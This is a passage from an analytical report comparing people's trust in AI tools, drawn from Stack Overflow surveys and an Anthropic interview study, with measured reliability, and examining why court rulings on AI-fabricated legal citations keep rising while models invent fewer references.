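Surveys cover far more people than experiments, but they often measure something other than how accurate people think AI is. Trust, for example, is a willingness to rely on a system, and it depends on how easily someone can check the output and how much harm an error would do. People may like a tool for being fast and cheap even though it is often wrong. Others may fear AI because they think it is accurate enough to replace them.

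Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has included questions about AI in its annual survey since 2023.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | |
| View them favourably | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust their accuracy | 42% | 43% | 33% | Question changed |
| Distrust their accuracy | | 31% | 46% | Question changed |

The figures for use come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and those for distrust from Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). The 2024 announcement, reposted in MSP Channel's *Gap between AI use and trust in its output continues to widen*, reported that trust was one percentage point higher than in 2023. The drop in 2025 surprised the company's analyst, who told TechRepublic she had expected confidence to grow as the tools matured.

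Stack Overflow has published several different trust figures for 2025. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) quotes both 29% and 33%, and a drop from 40% to 29%. The figures may cover different groups of respondents, but trust fell by about ten points on either set.

A change in the answer options probably doesn't explain the drop in trust. Stack Overflow's retrospective mentions that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option, which could have drawn people away from saying they trusted AI. However, Stack Overflow's *Your developers need smarter AI tools* gives figures that match the 2024 survey, with 42% trusting AI output, 31% distrusting it and 27% doing neither. If people could already choose a neutral answer in 2024, that option can't explain the drop. Distrust also rose by 15 points, which a neutral option would not cause.

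Changes in who responds are harder to rule out. As Our World in Data notes, anyone can take part, and Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Responses fell from over 65,000 in 2024 to about 49,000 in 2025 and 31,000 in 2026. Developers who are happy with AI's answers have less reason to visit the site, so the remaining respondents may be more sceptical of AI than those who left.

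Average trust also depends on which countries the respondents come from. In 2025, 56% of Indian developers trusted AI tools, compared with 22% of German developers. But replacing Indians with Germans in a tenth of the sample would have lowered average trust by only 3.4 points, about a third of the actual drop.

In 2026 the survey asked when developers trust AI instead of whether they do. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that more than 87% now have some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". These were the answers:

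| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes developers who trust AI only when they can check it. A developer who said in 2025 that they somewhat distrusted AI's accuracy could easily have chosen that answer a year later without changing their mind. The results could equally be reported negatively, as only 7% of developers trusting AI with important decisions, but neither figure is comparable with those from earlier years.

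Favourability gives a better comparison. Between 2024 and 2025, positive views fell from 72% to 60% and negative ones rose from 6% to 20%. Both changed little in 2026, to 62% and almost 22%. Among developers who use AI every day, 71% had positive views, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Using AI may make people like it more, but people who like it are also more likely to use it every day.

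### Trust compared with measured results

Between 2024 and 2025, developers' trust in AI tools fell while the tools' measured performance improved. In Princeton's tests of agents released from March 2024 onwards, accuracy rose steadily and reliability rose slightly. The best scores on AA-Omniscience's factual questions rose sharply between November 2025 and September 2026, but developers' overall opinion of AI tools hardly changed between the 2025 and 2026 surveys.

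Timing may be part of the explanation. Stack Overflow published its 2025 results on 29 July, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-5, so respondents were judging older models.

Developers were also using AI for different work. The share using agents was 31% in the 2025 survey and 59% in a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026. An agent that edits a whole program has more chances to make a serious mistake than a tool that suggests the next line. Developers could therefore be right that they were seeing more failures, even though newer models would have failed less often at the old tasks.

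### Unreliability as a worry

In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* analyses the answers of 80,508 people. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Only 6.7% mentioned existential risk.

Most of those who complained about unreliability had experienced it. Across the entire interviews, Anthropic found that 37% of respondents said unreliability got in the way of good decisions, and 29% had seen this firsthand, not counting what they had read in the news. For these users, at least, failure reports were not the main source of the worry.

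People can encounter more failures even as a system improves, because they use it more. If a chatbot fails 5% of the time, someone who uses it 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the failure rate falls to 1% but the same person uses the chatbot 300 times, that chance rises to 95%, and the expected number of failures rises from one to three.

Many respondents worried about unreliability, but this did not determine what they thought of AI. Two thirds viewed AI positively overall, and concern about jobs and the economy best predicted respondents' attitudes. Lawyers were especially likely to have encountered unreliable answers, which nearly half of them mentioned, but they also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions.

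The respondents were all active Claude users who had chosen to take part, and Anthropic asked about their hopes before their concerns. Claude sorted the answers into categories. More importantly, a single survey can't show whether unreliability worried people more or less than it had a year earlier.

Surveys of the wider public may measure trust in AI companies rather than perceived reliability. Anthropic found that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Someone could lack that trust and still believe that ChatGPT is nearly always right.

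### Has the gap changed?

When trust in AI falls as its accuracy rises, perceptions of its reliability may become either more or less accurate. Suppose developers once believed AI was right 80% of the time when the true figure was 60%, and later believed 70% when it was 75%. They would have gone from overestimating it by 20 points to underestimating it by 5. If they had instead believed 50% and later 40%, with the same true figures, their underestimate would have grown from 10 points to 35. A survey about trust could produce the same results in both cases.

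The experiments make the first case more plausible for developers, because those in METR's trial greatly overestimated how much AI helped them in early 2025. If others did too, the fall in trust that year was at least partly a correction. But METR studied only 16 developers and asked about speed, so this is weak evidence about what tens of thousands of people thought of AI's accuracy. It is even less clear what happened after 2025, when Stack Overflow changed its question.

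People may also be too optimistic about today's tools and too pessimistic about future ones. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, and the general public made some of the largest underestimates. AI experts came closer but were also too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

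These predictions were mostly about what AI would be able to do and how much money it would make. People could have underestimated both and still been right about how often a chatbot would give them a wrong answer. The experts who forecast the result of METR's first trial, by contrast, overestimated AI.

To find out whether the gap between perceived and actual reliability is growing, researchers would need to ask a similar group of people every year what share of a fixed set of questions current chatbots will get right, then test the chatbots on those questions. If people guessed 70% one year and 80% the next, while the chatbots actually scored 75% and 95%, people would have noticed the improvement, but their underestimate would have grown from 5 to 15 percentage points.

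## Fabricated citations in answers and in court

Researchers and judges have both recorded references invented by chatbots, and their records seem to conflict. The latest models rarely make up a source when asked for a literature review, yet courts are issuing more rulings about made-up cases than ever.

### References in literature reviews

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4, and tried to find all 636 works it cited. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors. That left about 26% of all GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's that were both real and free of such errors.

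This is one of the 50 findings that Queen and Zou retested in 2026. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, but some other models still invented them. Turner interprets the results as showing that the leading models' fabrication rate is at or close to zero.

Queen and Zou class the finding as expired, but their criterion allows a fabrication rate of up to 11%, a fifth of the original 55%. At that rate, a review with ten references would contain about one fake.

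Progress before 2026 was also uneven. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models that found no consistent fall in the rate of invented citations. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 references from ten commercial models and found that improvement depended on which company made the model. These results are compatible with the retest if much of the gain came in 2026, or if Walters and Wilder's prompts are easier than the other studies' prompts.

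The same audit found that models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for any. People drafting a legal brief nearly always need citations, so they are especially exposed to fabricated ones.

### What the court database counts

In June 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. Their brief cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When challenged, the lawyers at first stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls hoping the story would spread widely enough to stop other lawyers from making the same mistake.

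Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has since collected such rulings from around the world in a public database, also called *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes a ruling if the court found or implied that someone relied on material hallucinated by an AI system, and discussed this more than in passing. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some cases in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Most entries concern fake citations, but one concerns a Brazilian lawyer who filed a fable co-written with ChatGPT. The database does not include fake citations that no court noticed.

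| Date | Cases listed |
|---|---|
| About the end of May 2025 | 129 |
| 16 July 2025 | 212 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The 2025 figures come from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* and from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a mailing-list message by Jones (2025). The latest figure comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data and has analysed the database's downloadable file.

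The total grew tenfold in the 15 months after July 2025. A running total can only go up, so the rate of additions is more informative. Charlotin added about four cases a day between July 2025 and May 2026, and about five a day from then until October 2026. Some of these were newly discovered older rulings, but *Commit or Abstain?* dates 1,264 of 2,203 entries to 2026.

By Vaquill's count, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases (68%) are from the United States. Of these, 885 involve people representing themselves, 587 involve lawyers, and about 20 involve others, such as expert witnesses. The Decoder's headline was misleading because it attributed all the cases to lawyers. Only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction, so not every entry represents a punishment.

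| Year | US entries involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026 (to 10 October) | 361 |

At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 465 such entries, a little over twice as many as 2025. That is still rapid growth, but much slower than the 15-fold jump the year before.

The barrister Matthew Lee runs a separate tracker for Britain. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* listed 76 cases in early September 2026, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* listed 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026). Lee includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, so his count is not directly comparable with Charlotin's.

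### Where a 32-fold increase could come from

Suppose, for illustration, that the number of reported court cases rises 8-fold while the failure rate falls to a quarter of its earlier level. The expected number of reports is exposure × failure rate × reporting probability, so exposure multiplied by reporting probability must have risen 32-fold (8 ÷ 0.25). This could happen if lawyers and litigants used AI for eight times as many filings and each fake were four times as likely to end up in the database.

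The required increase is smaller if the failure rate is measured per citation, because courts rule on whole filings. If a brief has 20 citations and each has an independent 55% chance of being fake, practically every brief will contain a fake. Cutting that chance by three quarters, to about 14%, would still leave a fake in 95% of briefs. For cases to rise 8-fold, exposure multiplied by reporting probability would then need to rise only slightly more than 8-fold. The rate per citation has to be very low before most briefs are free of fakes, and even at 0.5%, about one brief in ten would contain one.

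Good evidence shows that exposure has grown, but not by how much. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The share of users grew only 1.2-fold, but each may be using AI for many more documents.

There seem to be no comparable figures for people who represent themselves. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of weekly chatbot users in the United States rose about sevenfold between January 2024 and December 2025. If chatbot use for court filings grew in proportion, the probability of reporting would have to have risen about 4.5-fold to explain the rest of the 32-fold increase.

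Some people are exposed to AI fabrications without choosing to use a chatbot. A senior Crown prosecutor in England cited an invented case to the High Court, and The Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to a report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). A survey of whether lawyers use AI could easily miss this kind of exposure.

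The probability that a fake citation gets reported is harder to judge. A fake citation enters Charlotin's database only if the person who files it fails to check it, an opponent or judge notices it, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. Courts and opposing lawyers now have more reason to look for fakes than they did before *Mata*, and better tools. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers free tools for checking citations against court records, and Charlotin has built an automated checker.

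Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested how well AI models can do this checking. They planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent, caught 84.4% of the errors but took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55%, implying that about six in ten alarms were false. Such a tool could help a court find more fakes, but someone would still have to look up each citation it flagged.

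More checking has therefore plausibly increased the number of cases, but nobody appears to have measured the effect. Judges could also grow tired of fake citations and reject filings without discussing them, which would make each fake less likely to be reported. New duties for lawyers might also reduce the number of cases. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, which should keep some fakes out of filings.

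Better models could even make each fabricated citation more likely to be reported. Someone who has received 50 correct citations in a row may stop checking, so the next fake is more likely to end up in court. This is also conjecture, but it would explain how lawyers could get caught more often with tools that make fewer mistakes.

Some cases may also come from people who use older or weaker models. The failure rate in the formula is an average over the models people use, not the rate of the best one. Suppose 80% of AI-assisted citations come from models that invent 2% of them, and 20% come from models that invent 40%. The average is then 9.6%, and the weaker models produce 83% of the fabricated citations.

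The court records can't show whether this is happening. Of the 587 entries for American lawyers, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Only 117 name a tool, and about 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model. Even the name ChatGPT doesn't show whether the lawyer used a free or paid version, or whether web search was on.

The delay between filing and ruling also makes current models look worse than they are in the court record. If a ruling comes nine months after the filing, a decision from October 2026 concerns a document filed in January, when GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's newest model. The typical delay is unknown. A steady delay can postpone a fall in the number of cases, but it can't cause years of growth on its own.

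### Are legal questions harder?

Alternatively, the retest may have been too easy. Models may have learned to cite well-known research but still invent court cases. If so, the failure rate in legal work may not have fallen much.

Older results make this plausible. Walters and Wilder found that GPT-4 invented 18% of its references in literature reviews. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues in which GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of questions about federal court cases, and Llama 2 on 88%. The two studies counted different things, but the gap between GPT-4's two rates is large.

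Tools made for lawyers do better than general chatbots but still hallucinate. Many retrieve legal documents and base their answers on them. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for such tools. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. The problem has also reached the courts. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw.

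On HalluHard's legal questions, newer models with web search still had hallucination rates of about a third.

However, these percentages are not rates of invented cases. HalluHard's also include real sources that don't support the claim, and web search removed most of the invented references in that test. A brief that misdescribes a real case is a serious problem for a client, but a judge will find the error harder to spot than an invented case. These tests are good evidence that legal work remained difficult for AI through late 2025, but weak evidence that the newest models still invent cases often, because none of them tested a model as recent as GPT-6.1-Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5.

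Legal questions from non-lawyers may be especially hard for chatbots. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that people representing themselves often describe their claims in everyday words or rely on popular misconceptions about the law. A chatbot may accept the mistaken premise and build its answer on it. This could lead to more hallucinations for self-represented people, the largest group in the American data, but the paper presents this as a plausible assumption and does not measure it.

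Even if legal questions are much harder, that alone can't explain the growth in cases. If the failure rate in legal work had stayed the same, an 8-fold rise in cases would still require exposure multiplied by reporting probability to rise 8-fold. American lawyer cases actually rose 15-fold between 2024 and 2025. If the failure rate in 2024 was close to 58%, it could have risen by a factor of about 1.7 at most, because it can't exceed 100%. Wider use, better detection or both must therefore account for most of the growth that year. We don't know how much each contributed, or how far the failure rate in legal filings has fallen since.

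### Checking a random sample of filings

Researchers could settle the question by drawing a random sample of filings from each year and checking every citation, whether or not anyone had complained about it. They would also need to know which filings involved AI. The samples should cover the same kinds of courts every year and include enough filings from both lawyers and self-represented people to report results for each group separately.

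Some citations would fail the check because of typing errors or gaps in the legal databases. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) deals with the same problem in scientific papers by measuring how many references could not be matched to a real source before language models came into use. It treats only the later increase as a sign of hallucination. A sample of court filings from 2021 would provide a similar baseline.

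If 1% of 2,000 filings a year contained a fake citation, checking them all would turn up about 20 such filings, enough to put the true rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. At 20 citations per filing, that would be 40,000 citations to check each year. Software could match most of them to court records, and people could examine the rest.

Finding out who used AI would be harder, because people who filed a fake citation have a reason to deny using it. Courts could require a statement about AI use with every filing, but the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court considered such a rule and declined to adopt it. A confidential survey of the people behind the sampled filings might get more honest answers if nothing they said could be used against them.

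The results would give separate estimates of the quantities that the court database mixes together. The number of AI-assisted filings is the exposure, and the share of them with an invented citation is the failure rate after users' own checking. Dividing the database's count for those courts by the estimated number of filings with fakes gives the chance that such a filing becomes a public case. Researchers would have to allow each year's filings the same time to be noticed, perhaps 18 months, or the newest would look cleaner than they are.

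The illustrative calculation would be right if AI-assisted filings had grown 8-fold, a fake had become 4 times as likely to turn into a public case, and the share of AI-assisted filings containing a fake had dropped from 8% to 2%. If that share had stayed at 8%, the retest with literature reviews would be a poor guide to what happens in court.
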